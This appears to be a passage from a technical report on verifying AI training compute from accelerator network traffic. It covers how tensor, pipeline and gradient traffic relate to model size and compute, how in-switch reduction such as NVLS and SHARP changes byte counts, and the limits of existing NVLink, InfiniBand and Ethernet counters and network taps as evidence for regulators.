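| Tokens per replica | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Tensor traffic (GB sent) | 236.8 | 473.5 |
| Pipeline traffic (GB sent) | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Gradient traffic (GB sent) | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Total (GB sent) | 258 | 503 |
| Training operations | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^15 |

The pipeline figures are for a middle stage without interleaving. Meta used interleaving, so the real figures would be higher. Halving the number of replicas doubles the tokens each must process, and therefore doubles the tensor and pipeline traffic, but it reduces the gradient traffic by less than 1 percent.

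Meta's software also departed from the two-byte assumption by reduce-scattering gradients in a four-byte format. It did not gather the parameters a second time for the backward pass. If it gathered the parameters once per step at two bytes each, the gradient row would be about 18.8 gigabytes instead of 12.6. Meta didn't need to recalculate activations for texts of ordinary length, so four all-reduces per layer is correct for this run.

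For a later stage of training, Meta lengthened the texts from 8,192 tokens to 131,072 and divided each among 16 groups of accelerators. The number of replicas fell to 8, but each group of eight accelerators still processed 131,072 tokens per step, so neither the tensor nor the gradient traffic changed. The accelerators also had to exchange keys and values, which attention uses to pass information between tokens. In this model, they take up only 2,048 numbers per token, an eighth of the width. Assuming one exchange in each pass, this adds roughly 16 gigabytes per accelerator per step.

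### Why one total is not enough

A verifier who read 258 gigabytes per step from a single meter and applied the formula for plain data parallelism would conclude that the model had about 64 billion parameters. The same calculation would give 126 billion for the configuration with 64 replicas, but the model has 405 billion in both cases. Gradient traffic, the only part that directly reflects the number of parameters, makes up 5 percent of the first total and 2.5 percent of the second.

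Other estimates agree that gradients are a small part of the total, though they differ on how small. *Rail-only* (2023) calculated traffic for models with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 75 percent. Li and colleagues put that share above 99 percent for three models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters at Huawei. Tensor parallelism accounted for 53 percent of its traffic and sequence or context parallelism for 44 percent. Expert traffic came to 1.5 percent, gradients to 1.3 percent and pipeline traffic to 0.1 percent. The estimates should differ somewhat, because the gradient share falls as each replica processes more tokens between synchronizations.

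Li and colleagues also calculated the traffic of the non-expert models from only the architecture and the parallelism settings, and the results closely matched their measurements. This is encouraging for checking a developer's declaration, since the stated width, number of layers and division of the model determine a particular volume of traffic. Without a declaration, a verifier has to work backward from the volume, and many combinations of model and settings produce the same total. Published reports are little help because, as Avesani and colleagues note, they often leave out how the developer divided the work.

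Reporting separate totals for the scale-up and scale-out networks would remove much of the confusion. In the Llama configuration, tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the server, on NVLink, and all other traffic leaves the server. The eight accelerators in a server hold different parts of the model, so they can't sum their gradients within the server before sending them, as they could in plain data parallelism. All the gradient traffic therefore goes through the scale-out ports.

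If the accelerators also split their pipeline messages as described above, each one sends about 13.6 gigabytes per step over its scale-out port with 128 replicas, and about 14.6 gigabytes with 64. A verifier who knew that a replica occupied 128 accelerators and treated all of this traffic as gradients at two bytes per value would estimate 436 billion parameters from the first figure and 467 billion from the second. Both estimates are too high, but they are much closer to the true count than those from the combined total.

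This separation depends on the configuration, however. If pipeline messages were not split, the scale-out readings would be 21 and 30 gigabytes. In the long-text stage, tensor parallelism already used the server's eight accelerators, so the exchange of keys and values also had to cross the scale-out network, where it would produce more traffic than the gradients.

Mixture-of-experts training can make these kinds of traffic even harder to separate. In *Switching Efficiency*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modeled runs like that of DeepSeek-V3, which used expert parallelism in place of tensor parallelism. When the experts are spread over more than one server, much of the all-to-all traffic travels between servers and mixes with the gradient traffic. In their simulations of a 4,096-GPU cluster, switches forwarded the average byte about once for dense models and 2.4 times for mixture-of-experts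 models. Meters in the switches would count such bytes repeatedly, which is a reason to put the meters at the accelerators.

Hardware changes are also weakening the distinction between the two networks. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists scale-up networks of 72 Nvidia GPUs, 384 Huawei chips and 4,096 Google TPUs. The largest of these could hold 32 replicas the size of Meta's, which could exchange gradients without using any scale-out link. Huawei's UB-Mesh design uses one type of link for all connections, from those within a circuit board to those between racks. On such hardware, a verifier would have to separate traffic by destination instead of by network. Traffic differs enough between destinations for this to be useful. In the configurations that *Rail-only* analyzed, over 99 percent of GPU pairs exchanged nothing, and fewer than 0.04 percent carried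 tensor traffic.

### Tensor traffic as a measure of compute

Unlike gradient traffic, tensor traffic grows with the number of tokens, so it can lead to an estimate of compute without the batch size.

According to the follow-up Megatron paper, a layer of a GPT-style model has about 12h² parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and t accelerators share them, so each performs about 72h²/t operations per token in each layer. It also sends 8wh(t − 1)/t bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

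operations per accelerator ≈ 9h/(w(t − 1)) × tensor bytes sent.

The number of layers, tokens, steps and replicas all cancel out of the ratio of compute to tensor traffic. For the Llama model, the formula gives about 10,500 operations per byte, which matches the table's figures for both configurations. The corresponding ratio for gradient traffic depends on the number of replicas, and is about 200,000 operations per byte with 128 replicas and 400,000 with 64. A run's total compute could therefore be calculated from the total tensor traffic of its accelerators, but not from their gradient traffic alone.

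A verifier who knows both the tensor and gradient traffic could work out the batch size. Dividing tensor bytes by gradient bytes gives roughly (T/n)(t − 1)/(3h) when both use the same number of bytes per value. In the Llama example the ratio is 18.9, which implies that each replica processed about 132,000 tokens per step, close to the actual 131,072. Multiplying by the number of replicas gives the global batch size.

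The verifier still needs the width, the size of the tensor group and the number of bytes per value. Width is probably the easiest to bound. In the Llama 3 family it is 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 8,192 for the 70-billion one and 16,384 for the 405-billion one, so width grows only fourfold while parameters grow fiftyfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give 10,000 as the typical order of magnitude for large language models. A verifier who assumed a width of exactly 10,000 would underestimate the compute of the 405-billion-parameter run by about 40 percent. Published batch sizes vary much more than width does.

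A mistake about the size of the tensor-parallel group could cause a large error in the compute estimate, since the same measured traffic implies seven times as much compute for a group of two accelerators as for a group of eight. Records of which accelerators exchange data would help a verifier determine the group size. Overlooking the extra all-reduces from recalculated activations causes a smaller error. A verifier who assumed four all-reduces per layer when there were six would overestimate the compute by 50%.

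In runs that combine these methods, Li and colleagues found one regular block of communication for each micro-batch in each pass. With frequent enough readings, counting the blocks would show the number of micro-batches, and counting the all-reduces within a block would show how many layers the accelerator holds. With all-reduces 1.5 to 3 milliseconds apart, as in the tutorial, the second count would require hundreds of readings per second.

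Expert traffic has a similar advantage for mixture-of-experts models. Suppose each expert consists of two matrices that connect the model's width to an inner width f. The experts' arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to k, the number of experts each token uses. With many accelerators in the group, the ratio is about 3f/w operations per byte, where w is the number of bytes per value. Experts that a token doesn't use add no arithmetic or traffic. The estimate covers only the work done in the experts, so a verifier would have to add the attention blocks separately. It would also be wrong if the dispatch and return messages used different numbers of bytes per value.

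Low tensor-parallel traffic is weak evidence that a training run is small, because developers can train without tensor parallelism. The follow-up Megatron paper describes training its smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 32 GPUs without splitting any layers, and DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism at a much larger scale. Accelerators in such runs may do a great deal of arithmetic without sending any tensor-parallel traffic.

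### The same traffic in inference

A high reading is ambiguous too, because the serving systems that Zhu and colleagues describe also use tensor, pipeline, context and expert parallelism over scale-up links. In their study, evaluating a single serving configuration involved between 7,869 and 24,252 communication operations. For one recent model, GLM-5.2, communication took about a third of text-generation time. Scale-up meters would therefore record traffic all day even in a data center that never trains a model.

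Inference also has a different ratio of operations to bytes. It has only a forward pass, with two all-reduces per layer instead of four and about two operations per parameter instead of six, so each byte of tensor-parallel traffic corresponds to two-thirds as much arithmetic as in training. A verifier who mistook inference for training would overestimate the operations by half and would also be counting work that isn't training.

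The scale-out meter could help distinguish training from inference, because inference produces no gradients for replicas to exchange. But inference can also produce heavy scale-out traffic, since serving systems move stored keys and values between groups of accelerators. A verifier would need timestamped readings from both networks, because they couldn't tell from lifetime totals which NVLink bytes coincided with gradient exchanges.

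## Reduction inside switches and what it does to the byte count

The traffic formulas so far assume that the accelerators add the gradients themselves, which is why each sends nearly two gradients' worth of data per step in a ring all-reduce. Some of the switches that carry this data can do the adding instead. An accelerator attached to such a switch sends its gradient once and receives the sum. This technique, called in-network reduction, can almost halve the measured byte count without changing the model, the training data or the number of operations.

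### How a switch adds gradients

Suppose four accelerators share one switch, and their values for one gradient entry are 3, 1, 4 and 2. Each sends its value to the switch, which adds them up and sends 10 back to all four. Each accelerator sends one number and receives one, whereas in a ring it would send and receive an average of 1.5. The switch's final step, copying one number to several recipients, is called multicast, and it is also useful without the addition.

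A switch has too little memory to hold a whole gradient, so the data has to arrive in pieces. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019) describes SwitchML, a research system in which the switch keeps a small set of memory slots. Each server sends a few packets of its gradient, one per slot, and the switch adds up the packets for each slot as they arrive. When a slot has a contribution from every server, the switch multicasts the sum and frees the slot for a later piece. SwitchML's switches could add only integers, so the servers had to convert their gradients first.

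One switch can't serve a large cluster, so several are connected in a tree. *Flare* (2021), another research design, describes how each switch adds the gradients it receives from below and sends a single sum to its parent. The top switch computes the total and sends it back down, and each switch along the way copies it to the branches below. Each link between switches carries one gradient up and one down, so its byte count would be the same with eight accelerators below it as with thirty-two.

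### SHARP on InfiniBand and NVLink

Reduction inside switches is older than modern AI. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a historical survey, contrasts today's switches with 1980s designs that combined individual memory operations in the network. Gradients suit the technique better than single memory operations because they are long lists of numbers, so the overhead is spread over a lot of data.

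The best-known commercial version of in-switch reduction is SHARP, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. Nvidia introduced it with 100-gigabit InfiniBand switches for the small sums common in scientific computing. The second generation, on 200-gigabit switches, could handle messages as large as AI gradients but served only one job at a time. The third, on 400-gigabit switches, serves several jobs at once.

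With the H100 generation, Nvidia also put arithmetic units into NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs over NVLink. NCCL, the Nvidia library that much training software uses to move data between GPUs, calls this feature NVLS. Unlike in the simple scheme above, the GPUs control the process. Jiang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*. In a server with eight GPUs, each GPU handles an eighth of the data. It sends the switch a request for that eighth, and the switch forwards the request to all eight GPUs, adds the values they return and sends the sum to the requesting GPU. That GPU then sends the sum back to the switch, which copies it to all eight GPUs.

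This detour through the GPU costs extra traffic. For a gradient of wP bytes and n accelerators, the result is

bytes sent per accelerator per step = wP(1 + 1/n),

and each accelerator receives the same amount. The ring needs 2wP(n − 1)/n. With two accelerators NVLS therefore sends half as much again as the ring, with three they are equal, and beyond that NVLS sends less. Nvidia counts 2N + 2 transfers at each of N GPUs with the feature and 4N without it, and describes this as roughly half. The 4N is a little high, because a GPU has no need to send anything to itself, and a ring takes only 4(N − 1). For eight GPUs the comparison is 18 transfers against 28, a reduction of 36 percent.

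### Sent and received bytes for eight accelerators

Sharded training uses the two halves of an all-reduce separately. Switches can reduce the bytes each accelerator sends in the all-gather and the bytes it receives in the reduce-scatter. In an all-gather with multicast among eight accelerators, each accelerator sends its eighth of the data once and the switch makes the copies, but each accelerator still receives all the data. In a reduce-scatter, each accelerator still sends all its numbers to the switch but receives only its finished eighth of the sum.

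The table shows the traffic for each operation on the tutorial model's 256-megabyte gradient, in megabytes per accelerator.

| Operation | Sent, no switch help | Received, no switch help | Sent, with switch | Received, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, simple scheme | 448 | 448 | 256 | 256 |
| All-reduce, NVLS | 448 | 448 | 288 | 288 |
| Reduce-scatter, NVLS | 224 | 224 | 256 | 32 |
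| All-gather, NVLS | 224 | 224 | 32 | 256 |
| All-to-all | 224 | 224 | 224 | 224 |

In the NVLS rows, an accelerator's own share also goes to the switch and back. If it stayed on the accelerator, the two figures of 256 for reduce-scatter and all-gather would each be 224.

The last row matters for mixture-of-experts models. In an all-to-all, every message is different, so the switch has nothing to add or copy. Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, conclude that switches can't easily reduce this traffic. The step that returns the experts' results involves a sum, but Ye and colleagues left it out of their simulations because the sums are too fine-grained for in-network reduction to be practical. They also left out 3D-torus networks, the layout Google uses for its TPUs, because the switching is spread across the accelerators and doesn't suit a tree. For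 dense models in ordinary eight-GPU servers, they simulated switch reduction for tensor parallelism only. The share of received data that the accelerators could use directly, without adding it up first, rose from 64 to 99 percent.

### When the feature is on

NCCL can use NVLink reduction (NVLS) without the user enabling it. According to Nvidia's *Environment Variables*, NCCL by default detects whether a system supports NVLS, which requires Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) or later. It then chooses among NVLS, rings, trees and other methods based on the hardware and its layout, so a given operation may not use NVLS even on a system that supports it.

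InfiniBand reduction is off until an operator enables it. Nvidia's *NCCL-RDMA-SHARP Plugins* explains that it also requires a plugin that replaces NCCL's own communication between servers. The switches can process only a limited number of large sums at once. According to Nvidia's SHARP manual, matching network ports on different servers must also lead to the same first-level switch.

With default settings, switches may reduce data on one network but not the other during the same all-reduce. If a large cluster of eight-GPU servers sums the earlier 256-megabyte gradient within each server first, each accelerator sends 448 megabytes over NVLink and about 64 over the scale-out network when no switches reduce data. NVLS would lower the NVLink figure to 288 megabytes and leave the scale-out figure unchanged. Turning on SHARP as well would halve the scale-out figure to 32 megabytes. A verifier with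 separate readings for the two networks would need to correct each reading separately.

RCCL, AMD's equivalent of NCCL, accepts the NVLS setting so that existing scripts keep working, but AMD's *RCCL environment variables* states that the setting has no effect on AMD GPUs. UALink, a scale-up link standard that several companies can implement, makes switch reduction optional. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes two levels of support, and a UALink switch may have both, only the simpler one, or neither. A verifier would therefore be unable to determine which formula applies from the type of link alone.

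### What tests have measured

Most published tests measure speed, which is only indirect evidence about bytes. Nvidia reports that the second generation of SHARP doubled all-reduce bandwidth, which made the language model BERT train 17 percent faster in a 2021 benchmark. Nvidia also reports that, in eight-GPU servers, total bandwidth across the server rose by a factor of 1.5 from the A100 to the H100, while reduction bandwidth rose by a factor of three. The remaining factor of two is about what in-switch addition should provide.

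Sapio and colleagues measured much larger gains with SwitchML, which made training up to 5.5 times faster. In a test of communication alone, it was up to 2.9 times faster than NCCL with direct memory access and 9.1 times faster than NCCL over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol. Fewer bytes can't explain all of this, since SwitchML moves at least half as much data as a ring. They calculated that the gain over a perfectly efficient ring would be at most 1.8 times, and they attribute the rest to the overheads of real ring software. The number of bytes saved therefore can't be inferred from a speedup alone.

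The best support for the NVLS byte formula comes from Jiang and colleagues, who simulated an eight-GPU server packet by packet, including the detour through the GPU. Their simulated all-reduce performance differed from hardware measurements by 5.5 percent on average and by 2.6 percent for large messages. If the real system moved far more or less data than the formula implies, the error for large messages should have been larger.

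They also found that developers might avoid NVLS because it can't add numbers that have different scale factors. Low-precision formats often store a group of small numbers with a shared scale factor, so software that uses NVLS keeps the values at two bytes each. With eight GPUs, that means sending 2.25 bytes per value, while a ring that managed to send one-byte values would need only about 1.75, so switch reduction doesn't guarantee the lowest byte count.

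### Ethernet equivalents

Ethernet is behind InfiniBand here, mainly because no single company controls all the parts. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *EPIC* that a working system needs matching changes to communication libraries, network cards, switches and controllers, which are made by different vendors, none of whom benefits from investing alone. They propose EPIC as a common specification. It works with existing network cards that use RoCE, a protocol for direct memory access over Ethernet, and lets switch makers start with a simple version and add functions later. On a small testbed, EPIC sped up collective operations by up to 1.59 times and training by up to 1.38 times. It covers all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather, but leaves expert traffic to future work.

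The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification Update* listed in-network collectives as an area of work for the first version of its standard, and the network hardware maker Cornelis Networks lists them as a feature of its CN7000 generation. Considerable technical obstacles remain. Hoefler and colleagues note that a switch summing low-precision numbers must send intermediate results at higher precision to avoid rounding errors and overflow. Those results could easily be twice as large, which would cancel the saving on the links between switches. For now, the ordinary formulas are a safer assumption for an Ethernet scale-out network than for NVLink, but a new generation of switches could change that.

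### Why a meter should count both directions

If a meter counted only sent bytes, the effect of turning on NVLS would depend heavily on the operation. In the table, NVLS cuts the sent bytes of an all-gather to a seventh and raises those of a reduce-scatter by a seventh. In a 72-GPU rack, the all-gather figure would fall to one seventy-first of its value without NVLS. A meter that counted only received bytes would have the same problem with the operations reversed.

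When traffic in both directions is added together, NVLS reduces the byte count by the same proportion for each operation. With eight accelerators, the combined traffic falls from 448 megabytes to 288 for a reduce-scatter or an all-gather, and from 896 to 576 for an all-reduce. This is a 36 percent reduction, and it approaches half for large groups. A verifier who knows that NVLS handled all these operations can therefore apply one correction to the combined count without knowing how often the software used each.

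Fully sharded training uses two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter per micro-batch. If all three cover 256 megabytes, each of the eight accelerators sends 672 megabytes and receives the same amount without NVLS. With NVLS, each sends 320 megabytes and receives 544. The measured drop would be 52 percent counting only bytes sent, 19 percent counting only bytes received, and 36 percent counting both.

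The imbalance between sent and received bytes can be useful evidence of switch reduction or multicast. Without either, every byte one accelerator receives is a byte another has sent, so the group's totals must match. If the group has received 1.7 times as much as it sent, as in this example, the switches must have been making copies. An all-reduce doesn't create this imbalance, because its sent and received bytes fall together. Tensor parallelism mostly uses all-reduces, or equal numbers of reduce-scatters and all-gathers, so its totals also stay balanced.

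Reduction inside switches could distort the more promising estimates of compute, which rely on tensor traffic. In the Llama configuration with 128 replicas, each accelerator sends about 237 gigabytes of tensor traffic per step if the GPUs do the adding. With NVLS it would send about 152, and a verifier who used the ordinary formula would underestimate the compute by 36 percent. The batch-size estimate compares tensor bytes with gradient bytes, so if switches did the adding only for the NVLink traffic, it would come out at about 85,000 tokens per replica instead of 132,000.

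For gradients, the formula C ≈ 3TB/w becomes C ≈ 6TB/w when switches perform the whole all-reduce, where B is still the bytes each accelerator sends. The verifier therefore needs to know whether in-switch reduction was on, for which operations and on which network. NCCL's settings and logs would provide only part of this information, because PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, also gives programs direct access to NVLS, as *TokenWeave* (2025) notes.

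If the records are missing, a regulator who wants to avoid overlooking a large run should assume that the switches did the adding. If they did not, the estimate for a given batch size would be up to twice the true figure. A wrong guess about the batch size could cause a larger error, but this one could still put the estimate for a run of 6 × 10^24 operations above the European threshold.

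## What existing NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet counters record

All of these estimates start from a byte count, which most AI hardware can supply. Chipmakers and network companies build traffic counters into their products so that operators can find faulty cables and overloaded links. The counters differ in their units, the largest total they can hold and which traffic they include. A verifier who overlooks these differences could misread a total by a factor of four, or find that the counter stopped during the first second of the run.

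### NVLink

Operators usually read Nvidia's counters through NVML, a library that comes with the GPU driver, or DCGM, a tool for monitoring many GPUs. Nvidia's *Field Value Enums*, a reference page for NVML, lists separate NVLink counts for sending and receiving. Each count comes in two versions, one for the data alone and one that also includes protocol overhead (the headers and control messages a link needs to deliver the data). The counts are in kibibytes (1,024 bytes), and a program can read them for one link or summed over all links.

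The data-only count is the right one to compare with the traffic formulas, which cover only gradients and activations. DCGM's main NVLink fields, listed in Nvidia's *Field Identifiers*, count packet headers as well as the data delivered, so they read somewhat higher for the same transfer. DCGM also offers running totals, but only for NVLink 5, which arrived with the Blackwell chips, and later versions. Nvidia describes these totals only as bytes on the link, so it is unclear whether they include headers. A verifier could find out by having a chip send a known amount of data and checking the reading.

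NVML once let software reset, freeze and configure the NVLink counters. Nvidia's *group NvLink*, which documents the library's NVLink functions, marks all three as no longer supported. This makes the counts easier to trust, but it leaves open when they return to zero. Nvidia's energy counter restarts whenever the operator reloads the driver. If the NVLink counters did the same, they would lose their running totals at every driver update.

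For Rubin and later chips, NVML can also return a short history of each link's raw counter, sampled about every 100 milliseconds. Nvidia intends programs to collect this history every two seconds or so, and a program that waits much longer may lose samples. Because the counter is cumulative, a lost sample makes the timing less precise but doesn't affect the byte total. In the Llama example, with a step every 6.2 seconds, the history would give about 60 readings per step, which is plenty for counting steps. At the intervals in the tutorial by Avesani and colleagues, 30 to 70 tensor-parallel all-reduces would fit between two readings, so the sampling is far too slow to count them individually.

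### InfiniBand and the overflow problem

InfiniBand ports count data in units of four bytes. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Port Counters*, part of a manual for network-management software, defines the transmit counter this way. The count includes packet headers and may include packets with errors, but it leaves out the small packets used to manage the link. It covers all virtual lanes, the separate queues that share a port, so any storage traffic on the port is counted together with the gradients.

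The manual labels this counter "in bytes" but defines it in four-byte units, so a reader could easily be wrong by a factor of four. People who run such networks have also been unsure of the units. In *RDMA data from Zimon*, Kallback-Rose (2018) asked IBM staff on a mailing list whether a monitoring tool's readings were really in bytes per second, having seen the division by four in documentation from Mellanox, the InfiniBand company that Nvidia later bought.

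The counter's size matters even more than its unit. A 32-bit counter can count to 4,294,967,295, which is 17.2 gigabytes in four-byte units. A 400-gigabit port at its full 50 gigabytes per second fills it in about a third of a second. The Llama run's pace was slower, at about 13.6 gigabytes per step through each scale-out port, but it would still fill the counter before the end of the second step.

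Some counters wrap to zero when they reach their maximum and keep counting. The differences between readings still add up to the true total if someone reads the counter at least once per wrap. The 32-bit InfiniBand counters instead stop at their maximum, as Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes for the data and packet counters of Mellanox network cards. To keep a running total, the operator would have to read and reset such a counter several times a second. A verifier would then have trouble telling an improper reset from the thousands of routine ones.

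Wider counters remove the problem. Lameter (2015), in *IB 64 bit counter support*, proposed a change to let Linux read 64-bit versions of the port counters, where the existing code assumed 32 bits. Monitoring software has since added support for 64-bit values. For example, Debian's *class_infiniband.go*, which reads these counters on Linux, stores the transmitted data as a 64-bit number. The table shows how long different counters would take to fill on a link that sends continuously at full speed.

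| Counter | Unit | Width | Holds | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand port, 400 Gb/s | 4 bytes | 32 bits | 17.2 GB | 0.34 seconds |
| InfiniBand port, 400 Gb/s | 4 bytes | 64 bits | 74 exabytes | 47 years |
| Ethernet port, 400 Gb/s | 1 byte | 32 bits | 4.3 GB | 0.09 seconds |
| Ethernet port, 400 Gb/s | 1 byte | 64 bits | 18 exabytes | 12 years |
| All NVLinks of a Blackwell chip | 1 byte | 64 bits | 18 exabytes | 237 days |

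The NVLink row assumes that Nvidia stores the total as a 64-bit number. With the links full, that counter would overflow after 237 days. Real training doesn't keep them full, and at the rate of tensor traffic in the Llama run the counter would last about 15 years. Still, someone designing a meter for the lifetime of a chip should check that the counter won't overflow. Counting in kibibytes instead of bytes would extend the 237 days to more than 600 years.

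### Ethernet and other makers' chips

Ethernet equipment counts bytes (octets) separately for each direction. The older 32-bit counter would wrap back to zero about twelve times a second on a 400-gigabit port, so fast ports need the 64-bit version. The count includes each packet's headers but not the short preamble and gap that separate packets on the cable.

Most AI clusters on Ethernet use remote direct memory access (RDMA) because it lets network cards move data directly between the memories of different machines without involving the operating system. If the operating system counts only the packets it handled, its total can miss nearly all of the training traffic. A verifier therefore needs the network card's own count of everything that passed through the port. Linux also provides separate RDMA hardware counters for each port, though the selection varies between card makers.

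Tenstorrent, whose AI chips communicate over built-in Ethernet links, reports a rate instead of a total. Its monitoring software divides the number of words a link has sent since the previous sample by the elapsed time and gives the result in megabytes per second, according to Tenstorrent's *tt_fabric_tx_bandwidth_megabytes_per_second*. A verifier could multiply by time to recover the bytes, but only for periods when the software was taking samples, and the chip updates the figure only if the operator has switched on telemetry for that workload. Where the software knows the layout, it labels each reading with the chip and channel at the other end of the link. Nvidia's totals lack these labels, which would help a verifier find tensor-parallel groups and tell separate training runs apart.

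### Overhead and retransmission

Most hardware counters include some bytes that the traffic formulas leave out. A typical packet on an Ethernet RDMA network has about 60 bytes of headers and checksums, which add 1.5 percent to a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data and 6 percent to one carrying 1,024. This causes the same percentage error in a compute estimate based on tensor or gradient traffic, which is small compared with the error from an unknown batch size. But it is too large an error for finding the cluster size from gradient traffic per accelerator, which requires accuracy better than 0.1 percent.

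Zhu and colleagues modeled several other sources of extra bytes on scale-up links. On NVLink and similar designs, the receiver returns a small credit packet when data arrives, which lets the sender send more. Even a one-way transfer therefore produces some traffic in the other direction. Links also add redundant symbols so that the receiver can correct errors. These symbols lengthen the stream on the cable, but packet-level counters don't count them.

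When the receiver can't correct an error, the sender resends the packet. Some protocols resend only the failed packet, but others also resend every packet sent after it, so a single error can add many packets to the count. Nvidia's tools count retries on recent NVLink versions, and NVML reports the numbers of retried and transmitted blocks. A verifier could use the ratio of the two to correct the count. Without a correction, a run on poor cables would look slightly larger than it was, though for a regulator overestimating is safer than underestimating.

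### Software records of the same traffic

Communication libraries can also record the operations a training program calls. NCCL Inspector, an optional add-on to Nvidia's NCCL, logs each type of collective operation with its message size, duration, algorithm and number of participants. In Nvidia's example, 32 GPUs in four servers ran a reduce-scatter using a ring. The log lists a message size of 134 to 135 megabytes, a bandwidth of 44.1 gigabytes per second and a duration of 0.104 seconds.

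Multiplying bandwidth by duration gives about 4.6 gigabytes per GPU, some 34 times the listed message size. The message size probably refers to the finished slice that each GPU ends up with. In a ring of 32, each GPU sends 31 such slices, or about 4.2 gigabytes. The sum of the message sizes would therefore be far smaller than a hardware counter's total, even if both were correct.

Logs like these would be more informative than a byte total if a verifier could trust them. They include the number of participants, which gradient traffic per accelerator barely reflects, and the algorithm, which indicates whether NVLink switches did the adding. They also include a job number, so a verifier could separate two runs that shared a data center. But the operator has to build and enable the add-on, and in the mode meant for live dashboards, the add-on continuously overwrites its output file, so the history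 exists only in the operator's own database. The logs also cover only traffic that goes through NCCL.

AMD's *RCCL Network Telemetry* describes a feature that reports both software and hardware byte counts. The software adds up the bytes that each process sends and receives through a network card. It also reads the card's hardware counters when the process first uses the card and again when the process ends, and records the difference. If the hardware count is much larger than the software count, another program was probably using the card or the network was resending a lot of data.

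AMD documents gaps in the software counts. In one configuration, the receiving side isn't notified when data arrives, so the received total is always zero. The software may also fail to track some connections. It reports how many it missed but omits their traffic from its totals. The feature is off by default and writes its file only when the process ends. In AMD's tests on two eight-accelerator servers, it slowed operations on messages of around 200 kilobytes by 6 to 8 percent but had no measurable effect on messages of several megabytes or more. Most gradient exchanges in large models are in that upper range, so speed is probably not a reason to leave the feature off.

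### Where to count

A verifier has four main places to get a byte count, and none of them covers everything.

| Place | Who controls the count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The operator, through the chipmaker's driver and firmware | Scale-out traffic, except as part of a PCIe total |
| Network card | The operator, through the card maker's driver and firmware | All NVLink traffic |
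| Switch | The operator, through the switch maker's firmware | Traffic that doesn't pass through that switch |
| Tapped cable | The verifier, if the operator agrees to the equipment | Links without a tap, especially copper ones |

Measuring traffic at switches is attractive because there are fewer of them than accelerators, and DCGM can already report how much each NVSwitch port sends and receives. A verifier would use only the ports that connect directly to accelerators or servers, to avoid counting a byte again at every switch it crosses. Those readings would be close to those from meters on the chips, but the same operator controls both the switches and the chips.

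A network tap, the only one of the four that a verifier could own outright, copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) gives the most detailed assessment. It considers taps that would timestamp each message, compute a short fingerprint of its contents, sign the result and send it to a log. The verifier could later check the log against the operator's account of what the chips were doing.

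On optical fiber, a simple splitter can divert some of the light to the tap, as long as enough still reaches the receiver. Equipment already exists that can process traffic at 800 gigabits per second, and automated stock trading uses similar devices. Copper is much harder to tap, because the tap has to receive the electrical signal, decode it and send it on. Either the switch maker could add an output for copied traffic to its chips, or a signal repeater could be put in the cable. The repeater would delay the data by around 60 nanoseconds and would also need its maker's cooperation. By nacicankaya's estimate, either option would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

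This seriously limits a byte meter, because short connections within a rack, including NVLink, usually use copper. In eight-GPU servers, NVLink runs through the circuit board, so there is no cable to tap. In the Llama configuration, taps on the optical cables leaving each server would capture the gradients and pipeline messages but miss the tensor traffic, which is over 90 percent of the bytes and the better basis for estimating compute. The verifier would have to get the tensor byte count from the chip or the NVSwitch.

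Taps would also cost less where they are less useful. Taps where the data center connects to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center. They would show requests, answers and remote access, but hardly any of the traffic of a run that stays within the building. Taps on the links between accelerators would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, even with random sampling instead of full capture.

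A tap that only counted bytes would be simpler than the one in this scheme. It would need only each packet's length, so it could skip the fingerprints and would still work if the payload were encrypted. Sampling would also be less of a problem, because taps on a random tenth of the links would give an unbiased estimate of total traffic, with an error that shrinks as more links are tapped. An operator might also accept such a tap more readily, since it would output only a few numbers. In nacicankaya's design, the operator can put its own splitter on the tap's outgoing cable to see everything the verifier receives.

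### From diagnostic counter to evidence

Today's counters are designed for people who want an accurate reading. A counter would have to meet four further conditions for a regulator to rely on it when the operator might not want an accurate reading.

The count has to be cumulative, so that a gap between readings doesn't lose any traffic. The 64-bit InfiniBand counters and the NVLink 5 totals are cumulative, but Tenstorrent's figure is a rate. Nobody should be able to reset the count without leaving a trace. Administrators can clear InfiniBand port counters with ordinary tools, and any count kept only in working memory disappears when the power goes off. A meter could allow for legitimate restarts by storing its total permanently, as a car's odometer does, or by keeping a count of resets that never decreases.

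The reading also needs a digital signature from the chip. It now passes through the operator's driver, monitoring software and database before anyone else sees it, and an error or alteration at any of these points would look like a real value. The signed message should include the time or a fresh number from the verifier to show that the reading is current. The signature must also identify the particular chip, since a total is of little use if the verifier can't tell which of 16,000 accelerators it came from.

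Nvidia's NVML guide already lists data formats for a GPU's certificate and for an attestation report, a signed statement about the chip that customers use in confidential computing. Software receives the NVLink counts unsigned. Adding them to a signed report might be a modest change, but the signature would show only which chip reported the number, so a verifier would still have to trust the firmware that produced it.

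RAND's proposal to adapt existing counters takes this approach. Ansari considers it the cheapest of three ways to build a meter into the chip, because the circuits are already there, but the weakest against a dishonest operator. The second would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each tracking a usage allowance. The third would put the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors all instructions and all data going in and out.

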